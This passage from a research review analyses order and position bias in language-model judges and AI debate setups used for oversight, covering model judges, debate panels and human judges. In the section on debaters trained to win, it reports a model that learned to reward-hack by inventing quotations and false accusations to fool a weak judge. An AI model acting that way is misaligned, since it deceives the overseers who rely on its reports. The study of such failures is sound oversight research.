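*Preference fairness* gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts. It runs from −1, when every pair is inconsistent and goes to the answer shown first, to +1, when every pair is inconsistent and goes to the answer shown second. Let p be the number of inconsistent pairs that lean to the first place and r the number that lean to the second. The published formula multiplies each count by its share of all inconsistent pairs and takes the difference, which simplifies:

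$$r \cdot \frac{r}{r+p} - p \cdot \frac{p}{r+p} = r - p$$

The result is then rescaled to fit the range. If the limits are the two extreme cases just described, preference fairness is (r − p)/n for n pairs.

| Judge | MT-Bench stability | Consistency | Fairness | DevBench stability | Consistency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
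| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The stability column shows that the reversals aren't just noise. GPT-4's 0.97 on MT-Bench means that about 9% of prompts split two to one over three runs, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 6% of the time. With the order swapped, GPT-4's verdicts differed 18% of the time.

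Consistency and fairness are most useful together. Claude 3 Haiku was inconsistent on 77% of DevBench pairs, and its fairness score of 0.75 means that nearly all of those verdicts favored the second answer. GPT-4 was inconsistent on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, but those verdicts split about evenly, with roughly 10% favoring the second answer and 8% the first. Counting only how often GPT-4 chose the first answer would therefore have missed the effect of order on those verdicts.

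The direction of the bias can also change from task to task for the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no overall preference on MT-Bench but clearly preferred the second answer on DevBench, where GPT-4 preferred the first. Earlier, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had reported that most model judges favour the first position, while Liu's judges preferred the second. A correction learned on one task, such as always deducting a few points from the second speaker, could worsen the bias on another.

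### Close cases

Shi and colleagues found that prompt length had little effect on judges' consistency. The difference in quality between the two answers mattered much more, and judges were most consistent when one answer was clearly better. This is plausible, but the study's method partly guarantees it, because the researchers inferred the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted each inconsistent pair as a tie. If a judge reversed its verdict on every pair, this method would score all the answers as equally good, whatever their quality.

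A better test sets the difficulty in advance. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers shown in both orders. In the easiest version, the models chose between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and had a passage containing the correct answer. A harder version left out the passage, and a third offered two irrelevant answers, so there was no good reason to choose either.

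They added two sets of pairs in which the better option is a matter of human opinion. One contains human-rated long answers to open questions. The other contains 807 pairs of arguments from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In each pair, one argument had persuaded the original poster, and the other was the most similar reply that had not. The models saw both arguments without the original post.

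Applying the formula for the first speaker's win rate to their accuracy figures gives the approximate share of choices that went to the option shown first:

| Model | Questions with the passage | Rated answers | Persuasive arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 73% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 59% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 51% | 65% | 26% |
| Gemini 2 | 51% | 48% | 35% |
| Phi-4 14B | 51% | 64% | 18% |

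When the passage settled the question, the order of the answers hardly mattered. When both answers were irrelevant, Gemma chose the first 41% of the time. The other models had a stronger bias, some toward the first answer and some toward the second, though they also failed to give a valid reply in up to a quarter of cases. The bias clearly grows with difficulty, but three levels of difficulty are too few to establish that the growth is exponential, as Labruna and colleagues claim.

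The last column is the most relevant to debates. All five models preferred the second argument, by far larger margins than any in the first column. Their accuracy was also poor, ranging from 50% to 62% when averaged over both orders, so in many pairs they had little besides position on which to base a choice.

Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from online discussions that the stronger argument tends to come later, as a correction of the weaker one. But these arguments replied to the same post, not to each other, so the second did not gain its advantage by rebutting the first. A judge with this habit would favor the side shown second even in a simultaneous debate, which would look like a last-word advantage. This explanation remains a guess, since the prompts and the material also differ between the datasets.

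Debates meant for overseeing AI systems are likely to be close, because the two debaters are often copies of one model, the judge can't answer the questions alone, and training makes both sides more persuasive. Measurements of positional bias on easy questions will probably understate the bias in such debates.

### Panels of judges

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several judges cancel out one another's biases, using two kinds of panel. In the first, a judge scores two answers, a critic attacks the verdict, and the judge decides whether to revise it, for up to three rounds. This debate is about the verdict and is separate from the material being judged. In the second, several models judge independently, and a meta-judge reads their verdicts and either selects one or writes its own.

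Arguing with a critic made the judges less consistent. Without a critic, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict in both orders on 82% of MT-Bench pairs. After one round with a critic, the figure was 72%, and two more rounds did not return it to 82%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 79% to 65% over three rounds. The size of the drop depended a good deal on the critic. After one round, a judge based on Qwen 32B fell from 77% to 75% with Llama 3.3 70B as its critic, and to 59% with DeepSeek-V3.

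Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their results could also mean that debate makes verdicts less stable in general. They told the critic to be inclined to disagree, and a judge that faces an objection every time may change its verdict more often for reasons unrelated to order. Consistency also fell in their tests of other biases, such as the preference for long answers, which is consistent with this explanation. Distinguishing the two explanations would require repeating the panel's discussion without swapping the order, as Shi and colleagues did for single judges.

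Panels whose judges did not argue with each other did better. On a second dataset, GPT-4o-mini was consistent on 79% of pairs when judging alone and on 85% when it wrote its own verdict as a meta-judge with a pool of four judges. Pools of two did not reliably improve consistency. Majority votes and meta-judges can only cancel biases that point in different directions, and all five models leaned the same way on Labruna's persuasive arguments.

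Ma and colleagues also tried a critic whose attention they had altered so that the order of the two answers could not affect it. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench rose from 79% to 83%. Llama 3.3 70B ended at 79% on the second dataset, still below the 82% it scored alone.

### Newer judges

Models tested in late 2025 and 2026 still show the bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often a judgment failed to reverse properly when the two answers in a pair swapped places. Across 1,120 pairs, the rate was 76% for Llama 3 8B, 44% for Qwen 3 4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose between the summaries in 1,200 pairs. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the lowest rate, and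 in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

Smaller tests gave similar results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. The newer GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance, but 29 questions are too few to show that the bias had shrunk. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 16 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B gave the most consistent answers when the same prompt was repeated (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but was also among the most biased by position.

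These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 18% to show a trend. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent on 31% of MT-Bench pairs and 53% of DevBench pairs, against 76% for its close relative Llama 3 8B on other material, so the choice of pairs can matter as much as the choice of judge. Two similar summaries are also harder to tell apart than a good and a bad answer. The 2026 figures do show that a recent model can't be assumed reliable when shown only one order. The models named here are small or well behind the strongest of late 2026, and they were comparing answers or summaries, so it is still unknown how strongly the best current judges favor one position when they read a debate.

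### When the speeches would have been different

In a simultaneous debate, swapping the order in which the judge reads the speeches can capture the whole order effect, because the speeches would have been the same in either order.

Swapping the order of a sequential debate can put replies before the arguments they answer, which may confuse the judge. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank the arguments in a debate by strength and compared the rankings with a formal method that calculates each argument's strength from what attacks and supports it. They then shuffled the arguments for one model, Llama 3 70B, without changing which arguments attacked or supported which. With the best prompt for short debates, the correlation with the formal ranking fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on those debates. With the same prompt, it fell from 0.35 to 0.17 on the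 jury-room drama *Twelve Angry Men*. So a judge that changes its verdict when a sequential debate is swapped may be favouring a position in the order, or may have failed to follow the debate.

Even a judge that follows the swapped transcript perfectly is reading speeches written for a debate that A opened. If B had opened, B would have had nothing to rebut, and A would have written its speeches after seeing B's. Suppose A wins 60% of the debates it opens, and 55% when the judge reads those same transcripts with B's speeches first. When the debaters start again with B opening, A wins 40%. The full order effect is 20 points. Swapping the transcript detects only five of them, and the other 15 come from differences in what the debaters wrote.

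## Debates run in different speaking orders before a model judge

In the 1,740 sequential debates run by Carro and colleagues, the second debater won more often than chance can explain in five of six model pairings.

The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. The researchers began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Every pair of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for a total of 290 debates per pair.

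If order made no difference, the second debater should win about 145 of a pairing's 290 debates. The standard deviation of that count is 8.5, so a result needs about 163 wins, or 56%, to pass the usual 5% test. Five of the six pairings were far beyond what chance would produce. The exception was o3 against Gemini, which missed the threshold. o3 won 76% of those debates, and speaking order changes fewer results when one side usually wins anyway. An advantage that would give the second speaker 60% of the wins in an even match would give it about 57% here, or 166 wins. That is just above the threshold, so missing it is weak evidence against an order effect.

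The same four models also debated simultaneously, with each model defending both sides and Haiku reading every transcript in both presentation orders. The top of the ranking stayed the same, but on the Elo scale (the rating system used in chess), GPT-4o finished 53 points above Gemini in simultaneous debates and 6 points below it in sequential ones. How often each model opened can't explain this change, since they all opened equally often. Gemini may be better at using an opponent's latest speech, or the difference may come from how the two formats assigned sides.

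Carro's team averaged the results of the simultaneous debates over both presentation orders, so the averages don't show whether Haiku also favours the later speech when neither debater has seen the other's. Its predecessor, Claude 3 Haiku, strongly favoured the second answer in the software tests by Shi and colleagues.

### The opener also chose the side

A bigger problem is that speaking order was tied to what each debater defended. The opening model chose its stance before each sequential debate, and its opponent got the other one. The prompt also described the judge to the debaters as a person whose views clashed with the opener's own. In the paper's example, a model that puts duty above retribution is told that its judge is vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often chose the stance this judge would like instead of their own. But the real judge had no such personality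 and was instructed only to be analytical and objective.

One question concerns a trial judge who has been offered a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. If the opener is told that a cynic who sees nothing wrong with bribes will decide the debate, it may well choose to defend taking the money. The second debater then has to argue for refusing it, before a model that presumably disapproves of bribery. The second debater will probably win, and would probably have won if it had spoken first too.

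Running the debate again with the other model opening solves this only if the two models choose different stances:

| Choices | First debate | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses X, B chooses Y | A opens for X, B replies for Y | B opens for Y, A replies for X |
| Both choose X | A opens for X, B replies for Y | B opens for X, A replies for Y |

In the top row, each model keeps its stance and only the order changes, which is a proper regenerated swap. In the bottom row, the debater arguing stance X opens both times, and the one arguing stance Y, which neither model favored, speaks second. Carro and colleagues argue that assignment can't explain the imbalance because each debater argues both stances and opens at least once. But both conditions hold in the bottom row, where assignment could still explain the whole result.

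The size of the problem depends on two numbers. Let s be the share of questions on which both models choose the same stance, and let q be the chance that the judge then sides with the stance left over. If speaking order has no effect at all,

$$\text{second debater's win rate} = \frac{1-s}{2} + s\,q$$

With s = 50% and q = 70%, the second debater wins 174 of the 290 debates (60%), which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

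Other results in the paper suggest that stance did matter a lot. Each question had 12 sequential debates, and on average 86% of the verdicts on a question went to the same stance, whoever was defending it. A judge tossing coins would score about 61% on this measure. Models also won more often when they defended what they believed. That held in the simultaneous debates, where every model argued both sides and position was balanced, so it isn't a by-product of speaking order. An opener who has adopted a view to please an imaginary judge is therefore likely to have the harder side. (On questions where the opener kept its own view, the bias probably runs the other way and hides some of the second speaker's advantage.)

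The 86% consistency also limits how much speaking order could have affected the verdicts. Suppose each stance on a question spoke second in six of the 12 debates. A judge that always favoured the second speaker would split its verdicts evenly between the stances, so with 86% consistency, the second debater could win at most 64% of the debates. But where every model chose the same stance, the second debater could win 86% of the time with no order effect.

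Counting only the questions on which the two models chose different stances would separate the two explanations. The data are public, so this needs no new debates. Second debaters won more often, but until someone does this analysis, nobody will know how much of the difference comes from speaking second.

### Accuracy can stay still while order decides debates

Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, named Alice and Bob, debated for three rounds on nine tasks, ranging from mathematics to reading comprehension, with 128 questions each. Alice's speech always came first in the transcript. The researchers concluded that Bob's extra chance to reply in the sequential debates was unimportant.

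Overall accuracy can hide an order effect. The experimenters balanced the position of the correct answer, so any advantage for Bob favored the correct answer about as often as the wrong one.

A preference for one speaking position that is strong enough to override evidence lowers accuracy, but by less than one might expect. Suppose an unbiased judge would side with the correct debater 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), and that speaking second doubles a debater's odds of winning while speaking first halves them. The judge would then side with the correct debater about 86% of the time when that debater speaks second and 60% of the time when that debater speaks first. If both orders are equally common, overall accuracy falls from 75% to about 73%.

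| Correct side speaks | Odds that it wins | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| First | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

Average accuracy is now 73%, only two points lower, while the second speaker wins 63% of all debates. On a task with 128 questions, the standard error of accuracy is nearly four points, so a two-point drop would be too small to detect. Pooling the nine tasks would help, but the drop would still be hard to establish. In Carro's test, the second debater would win about 182 of 290 debates with the same judge, far above the 163 needed for significance. The same bias could therefore produce a null result in one paper and a highly significant result in the other.

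The two sets of debates may also differ in substance. Kenton's questions had correct answers, and position tends to matter less when there is good evidence. His team also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. On a logic task, 11 of the 12 errors came from the judge's faulty reasoning, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. An extra rebuttal gives a debater little advantage if the judge can't make use of a good one.

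Kenton and colleagues tested directly for a positional preference and found one. They recorded whether the judge picked the answer in position 1 or position 2 and averaged the positions, so 1.5 means no preference. The average often differed from 1.5, more so in debate than when judges answered alone or questioned a single adviser.

Using both answer orders, with a newly generated debate for the reverse order, left that average where it was and only reduced its variance. This is what one should expect. A judge that picks position 2 in 60% of debates has an average of 1.6, and it will have the same average after the answers trade places. Swapping changes which answer benefits from the lean and leaves the lean alone. Mean accuracy didn't change either, since the single-order runs had already randomised the position of the correct answer. (In the single-order runs by Khan and colleagues the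 correct answer always came first, as Kenton's team learned from them privately, so there a swap could have changed accuracy a great deal.)

Kenton's team concluded that randomising the position is enough and that judging everything twice isn't worthwhile. That is right for estimating average accuracy, but less reassuring when a single verdict counts, whether as a decision about one answer or as one debater's reward. Randomising makes the error fall on each side equally often, yet a debater with the correct answer can still lose because of its position.

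### News items argued in both orders

Han, Zheng and Tang (2025), in *Debate-to-Detect*, reversed the speaking order in a system that sorts real news from fake. Copies of GPT-4o argue that an item is real (the affirmative side) or fake (the negative side) through opening statements, rebuttals, a free exchange and closing statements. The affirmative side normally starts. One judge then summarises the debate, and five others score the two sides on factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethics. Each divides seven points between the sides, for an odd total of 35, so there can't be a tie.

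Han's team tested 100 fake and 100 real items with the negative side speaking first. The verdict changed on seven fake items and five real ones, or 6% of the sample. It stayed the same on the other 188, where the score moved by no more than five points on 183 items and by up to ten on the remaining five. The team concluded that the system is robust to speaking order.

Some of those 12 changes probably have nothing to do with order. The debaters' wording varies randomly from run to run, so a rerun in the original order would change some verdicts too. The closest thing to that baseline is a second test, in which the researchers renamed the sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic" and nine verdicts changed. Reversing the order changed only three more verdicts than renaming the sides did, a difference that could easily be luck.

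But the measure could also miss a real effect, because Han and colleagues used the absolute difference between scores, which drops the direction of the change. If the side speaking last gained two points in every one of the 200 debates, nearly all of them would still count as strongly consistent. The direction of the changed verdicts matters too. If 12 changes split evenly between the sides, they would look like noise, but if all 12 favoured the side that had moved to last place, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in 4,000.

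Many of the debates may have been too one-sided for speaking order to change the verdict. In the paper's worked example, the claim that drinking strong liquor prevents COVID-19 loses by 10 points to 25. Even if five points moved from the winning side to the losing side, the score would be 15 to 20 and the verdict would still be "fake". The 6% is a fair estimate of how often reversing the order changes this system's verdict on this kind of news, but it is a much weaker guide to debates between evenly matched opponents.

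### Debaters trained to win

The debaters described so far had no training in debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B by having it debate itself about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. The debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously and the judge saw the speeches in random order, which keeps order from distorting the results but doesn't measure its effect.

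Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals affected the verdict. Their judges were right 77% of the time on debates and 75% of the time when two models argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches. If replies hardly affect a judge, an extra reply can't help much, and any advantage for the last speaker would have to come mainly from the position of its speech in the transcript. However, both closing speeches in these debates went unanswered, so neither debater had the advantage of being the only one with an unanswered reply.

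*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the critic speaks last. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and "reward hacking" here means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob argues that her solution is wrong, and a weaker model judges the debate. One Gemini model plays both Alice and Bob. The judge votes eight times, and Alice's reward is her share of the votes, while Bob's is the remaining share.

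In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem. The researchers attribute this to the judge's bias toward long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance even though Bob still spoke last, so speaking last was not enough by itself to dominate the game.

A weaker judge had to decide without reasoning first and in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, Bob learned to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accusing her of misreading the problem. These lies, which feature debate rules out, easily swayed the judge, and Alice had no turn left to expose them. When the researchers gave her a rebuttal, the judge's verdicts stayed closer to the truth as training went on, and her solutions became more accurate. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal did not help.

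The rebuttal gives Alice the last word, but it also gives her a second turn and the judge more text to read. To isolate the effect of the last word, one could compare this with a debate in which she writes the same number of extra words before Bob's critique. The order can't be randomised, as it can in a debate between two assigned answers, because a critique has to follow the solution. If the critique comes last, a judge that favours the final speech will therefore bias the rewards towards the critic throughout training, and the bias won't average out.

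The effect of an unanswered critique depends on whether the judge checks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of untrained debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three pairings. In the other two, judges checked the proposed answer far less often after a critic had spoken, and treated the objection itself as evidence. The debaters wrote each round simultaneously, and removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judges' performance.

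Rebuttals did affect accuracy in tests by Arcadia Alignment, a research group whose *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) uses a substitute for training that takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then favour the solutions that do best with the judge, much as training would. Adding a rebuttal gives the last word to the solution's author instead of the critic. With rebuttals, the selected solutions were more often correct on programming problems and visual puzzles. On formal mathematical proofs, the author's win rate rose by more than on the other tasks while accuracy fell, so the extra turn helped the author persuade the judge to accept wrong proofs. The three tasks had only 28 questions in total, and here too the author gained the last word and an extra turn together,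 so the tests can't separate their effects.

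## Human judges of debates between models

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, people who read debates between models sided with the first speaker about 61% of the time. The model judge in Carro's sequential debates, by contrast, favoured the second speaker more often. The human result comes from only four stories, though, and in each story the same side always spoke first.

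### Detective stories argued before 369 people

Researchers at Brown University took four short mysteries with known solutions from a puzzle website. For each mystery, one model debater accused the true culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect the site's readers had found most suspicious. The debate had three stages of two turns each, in which the debaters retold the case, made their accusations, and gave rebuttals. Participants never saw the original story, so the first account they read was the first speaker's.

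Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy, for a total of 68 debates. The team recruited 400 people online. Each read one debate and picked the accusation they believed, with a 50-cent bonus for getting it right. The team excluded 31 people who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast.

| Debates | Correct when the culprit's accuser spoke first | Correct when it spoke second | Chose the first speaker |
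|---|---|---|---|
| All (369 people) | 63% | 41% | 61% |
| Plain only (72 people) | 75% | 32% | 71% |

The last column uses the accuracy figures to calculate how often people sided with the first speaker. In the plain debates, 24 of 32 people were right when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 27 of 40 were wrong when that debater spoke second. So 51 of the 72 people (71%) sided with the first speaker.

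Accuracy over both orders was about 52%, barely better than chance. Who spoke first was a better predictor of a participant's verdict than who was guilty.

The second speaker had very little chance to exploit its position, even though the speeches alternate on the page. Each debater wrote from a content plan that the researchers had fixed in advance. It wrote its accusation without regard to the other side, and its rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation, not the opponent's words. Neither side answered the other's rebuttal. The debates were close to simultaneous, though shown in one fixed order, so the last-mover advantage of feature debate could hardly arise. Any effect of order would have come from how people read the speeches.

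### The same suspect always came first

The first speaker accused the culprit in two of the stories and the innocent suspect in the other two. Because speaking first was therefore not correlated with being right, the researchers conclude that they can estimate the effect of position "without confounding". However, the same side opened in all 17 versions of each story, so position was still tied to which suspect the speaker accused.

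The four suspects accused first were a quarterback's mother, a dinner guest named Fiona, a train porter and a professional wrestler. The 61% who chose the first speaker may have been influenced by speaking order, or they may have thought these four suspects looked guiltier than their rivals. The participants' answers alone can't show which explanation is right.

The cases differed in how convincing they were. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the team analysed, accuracy was 72% for the missing quarterback, 66% for a stolen necklace, 51% for a stolen trophy and 29% for a missing briefcase. The necklace story has a good physical clue, the dents that Fiona's pointed heels leave in the carpet. Of the 34 people who relied mainly on physical evidence in that story, 29 were right, against four of the other 16. The briefcase story has no comparable clue. The thief is posing as a porter,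 and he is given away by being a little aloof and wearing a well-pressed uniform. The innocent porter, who is accused first, strikes the victim as too elegant for the job, so many readers might suspect him whichever accusation they read first.

The table above would look the same if speaking order had no effect and those differences came entirely from the stories.

The published p-value, below 0.001, was calculated as if the 369 verdicts were independent. But about 92 people judged each of the four stories, so the experiment has closer to four data points on the effect of order. Two of the stories open with the culprit's accuser. Four stories can form six different pairs, so by chance alone those two would have the highest accuracy one time in six.

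### Other verdicts on the same cases

Comparing the participants with two other groups that judged these mysteries gives some idea of how much the stories can explain. The website's readers voted on every suspect after reading the full story, with no debate and so no first speaker. Six language models judged all 68 debates because the researchers used them to screen the rhetorical tricks. The researchers later dropped a plan to compare people with models, but they published every model's verdict.

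The table gives the share of each group that picked the true culprit over the innocent rival. For the site's readers, this is the culprit's share of the "guilty" votes against the two suspects. The participants are the 242 who gave an explanation.

| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Site readers | Model judges | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 84% | 51% | 72% |
| Necklace | First | 53% | 34% | 66% |
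| Briefcase | Second | 58% | 56% | 29% |
| Trophy | Second | 86% | 71% | 51% |

When the model accusing the real culprit spoke first, participants did about as well on average as the site's readers (69% against 68%). When it spoke second, they did much worse than the readers (40% against 72%). The difficulty of the original mysteries doesn't explain this, since each pair contains an easy one and a hard one. In the trophy story, about half the participants picked the wrestler, even though he was on stage in front of the school when the trophy disappeared.

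The models read the same debates as the participants, and they found the culprit more often in the last two stories than in the first two. This makes it less likely that the debates damaged the case against the culprit in the last two stories, perhaps by leaving out whatever had convinced the readers. Over all 68 debates, the models sided with the first speaker only 40% of the time.

Some of that contrast may come from the models, since several model judges favour the second position and the stories may have been in the training data of these six. Even so, it would be surprising if case strength alone produced the human pattern when both comparisons show the opposite.

 

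People probably did favour the first speaker, but four stories are too few to tell by how much. The 71% figure is especially uncertain because it comes from 72 people reading four debates. A better estimate would be easy to get. Someone could swap the two speeches within each stage of the published debates and show the result to new participants. The debates would still make sense because the speeches don't depend on each other's wording.

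The rhetorical tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 points on average, and they seem to have helped the second speaker more. The first speaker was already ahead in the plain debates, winning 71% of verdicts to the second speaker's 29%. The first speaker won 67% when it used tricks, and the second speaker won 50% when it used them. This comparison is rough because only 72 people judged the plain debates.

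### Primacy, recency and delay

Psychologists call an advantage for the first message a primacy effect and an advantage for the last one a recency effect. In the best-known experiment on these effects, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer. They grouped the material supporting each party, so that people received one whole case before the other (LibreTexts, *Primacy and Recency Effects*). They varied the delay between the two cases and the delay before the verdict.

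| Second case comes | Verdict comes | Which case gained |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the first | At once | Neither |
| Straight after the first | A week later | The first |
| A week after the first | At once | The second |
| A week after the first | A week later | Neither |

The proposed explanation was memory. When a week separates the cases and people give their verdict right after the second, the second case is fresh and the first has faded. When people take in both cases together, the first may interfere with learning the second, which starts to affect the verdict once both have had time to fade. But memory turned out to be a weak predictor of persuasion, according to Steven Smith's encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, and later results did not fit the theory neatly.

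Participants in the detective experiment read both sides in one sitting and decided immediately. Miller and Campbell found no advantage for either side under these conditions (first row of the table). Miller and Campbell's format should also have produced larger order effects than a debate with alternating turns, where the first speaker is never more than one speech ahead. The 61% therefore does not repeat the classic finding, and if it is a real order effect, forgetting is an unlikely cause. It is more likely that the opener benefited from telling the story first, because people who had already formed a picture of the crime may have fitted the second account into it.

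The wider research doesn't predict a direction either. Smith describes a 1957 volume by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale, in which many studies found primacy, others found recency and some found neither. In later work, Duane Wegener and his colleagues found primacy when people were willing and able to think a message through, and recency when they weren't. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that both effects tend to shrink when people feel responsible for a decision.

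These findings have different implications for hiring judges for AI debates. Tetlock's account implies that order should affect more conscientious judges less, while Wegener's suggests that they might lean more towards the first speaker. The detective data could help to decide between the two accounts because the researchers estimated each participant's reading speed, but they reported the effect of order only for all participants combined.

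Delay could matter more as debates get longer. A reviewer who reads one side's case on Friday, reads the other's on Monday and then decides is in a situation closer to the third row of the table, where the later case had the advantage.

### Order in earlier studies with human judges

Some earlier experiments could not have shown a speaking-order effect. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used human writers in place of models. Each writer argued for one of two answers to a question about a long story. Judges saw the two arguments side by side and had 90 seconds, during which they could also search the story. Neither writer replied to the other, so the only order was the arguments' position on the screen.

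Their data could still show whether people favour the argument in one position. The team released 2,944 arguments, two for each question, and the judgments. Three people judged each question with the arguments, giving roughly 4,400 verdicts, enough to detect a lean of about three percentage points. Other judges answered the same questions without arguments. If people favoured the first option in every condition, the cause would be the order of the answers, and any extra lean among those who saw arguments would come from the arguments. This analysis needs a record of which answer appeared in which position.

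The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added replies in which new writers each attacked one of the original arguments. Both opening arguments received a reply and neither reply received an answer, so again neither side had the only unanswered speech. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, judges were right on 72.8% of questions after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the replies. This small difference gives little sign of a large benefit from replying, although gains for correct and incorrect answers could have cancelled out.

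*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, compared human debaters with AI ones and found that debate helped judges more than hearing from a single expert. Later researchers cite it as a precedent for swapping the two sides' positions to counter positional bias. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues report that human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Overall accuracy can hide an order effect, so estimating the effect in either study would require the individual verdicts and a record of which side came first in each debate.

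The most promising data come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, writing simultaneously. The study's presentation swap removes the problem with the detective stories. Each participant judged only one debate, so habits from earlier debates can't affect the result.

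The main results for human judges are accuracy figures, which aren't broken down by the order of the arguments. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. About 320 participants gave a verdict on the debated statements after reading and before any group discussion. If they were split evenly between the two orders, the standard error on the share choosing the first argument would be just under three percentage points, so a preference as strong as 61% would stand out clearly in the data, which are public.

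A null result there wouldn't rule out first-speaker bias in the detective debates. These participants had to choose a statement and rate their confidence before reading anything, so they had already stated an opinion when they read the first argument. In the detective experiment, the judges first learned about the case from the first speaker.

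## Groups of models that must agree on one answer

In a joint-answer debate, speaking order affects the debaters directly because they also decide the answer. Xu and colleagues grouped one strong model with two copies of a weaker one. When the two sides disagreed and the group ended on one of their answers, it chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy differed much less, at 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

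### Ten trios and 798 questions

The strong model was always Gemini 2.5 Flash or the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Each was grouped in turn with five weaker models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, making ten trios. Every trio answered the same multiple-choice questions: 200 each from MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines) and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems), and 198 from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer at the end was final. In a pilot, agreement and accuracy had levelled off by the fourth round.

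With $a_F$ for the group's final answer, and $a_S$ and $a_W$ for what the strong model and the weaker model answered alone, the influence measure is:

$$\text{strong model's influence} = \frac{\text{number of questions with } a_S \neq a_W \text{ and } a_F = a_S}{\text{number of questions with } a_S \neq a_W \text{ and } a_F = a_S \text{ or } a_W}$$

About 45% of the questions meet the condition in the denominator. On the machine-key question, $a_S$ is the shaft's diameter and $a_W$ is the key's thickness. When the weaker copies spoke first, the group agreed on the key's thickness, so the question adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. If the group had agreed on the groove's diameter, another of the ten options, the question would have counted in neither.

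The neutral point of this measure is zero, not 50%, because the two weaker copies would outvote the strong model every time if no model ever changed its answer. So even when the strong model spoke last, at least one weaker copy switched to its answer in most of these disagreements.

| Benchmark | Influence, strong model first | Influence, strong model last | Accuracy, strong model first | Accuracy, strong model last |
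|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT | 81% | 73% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
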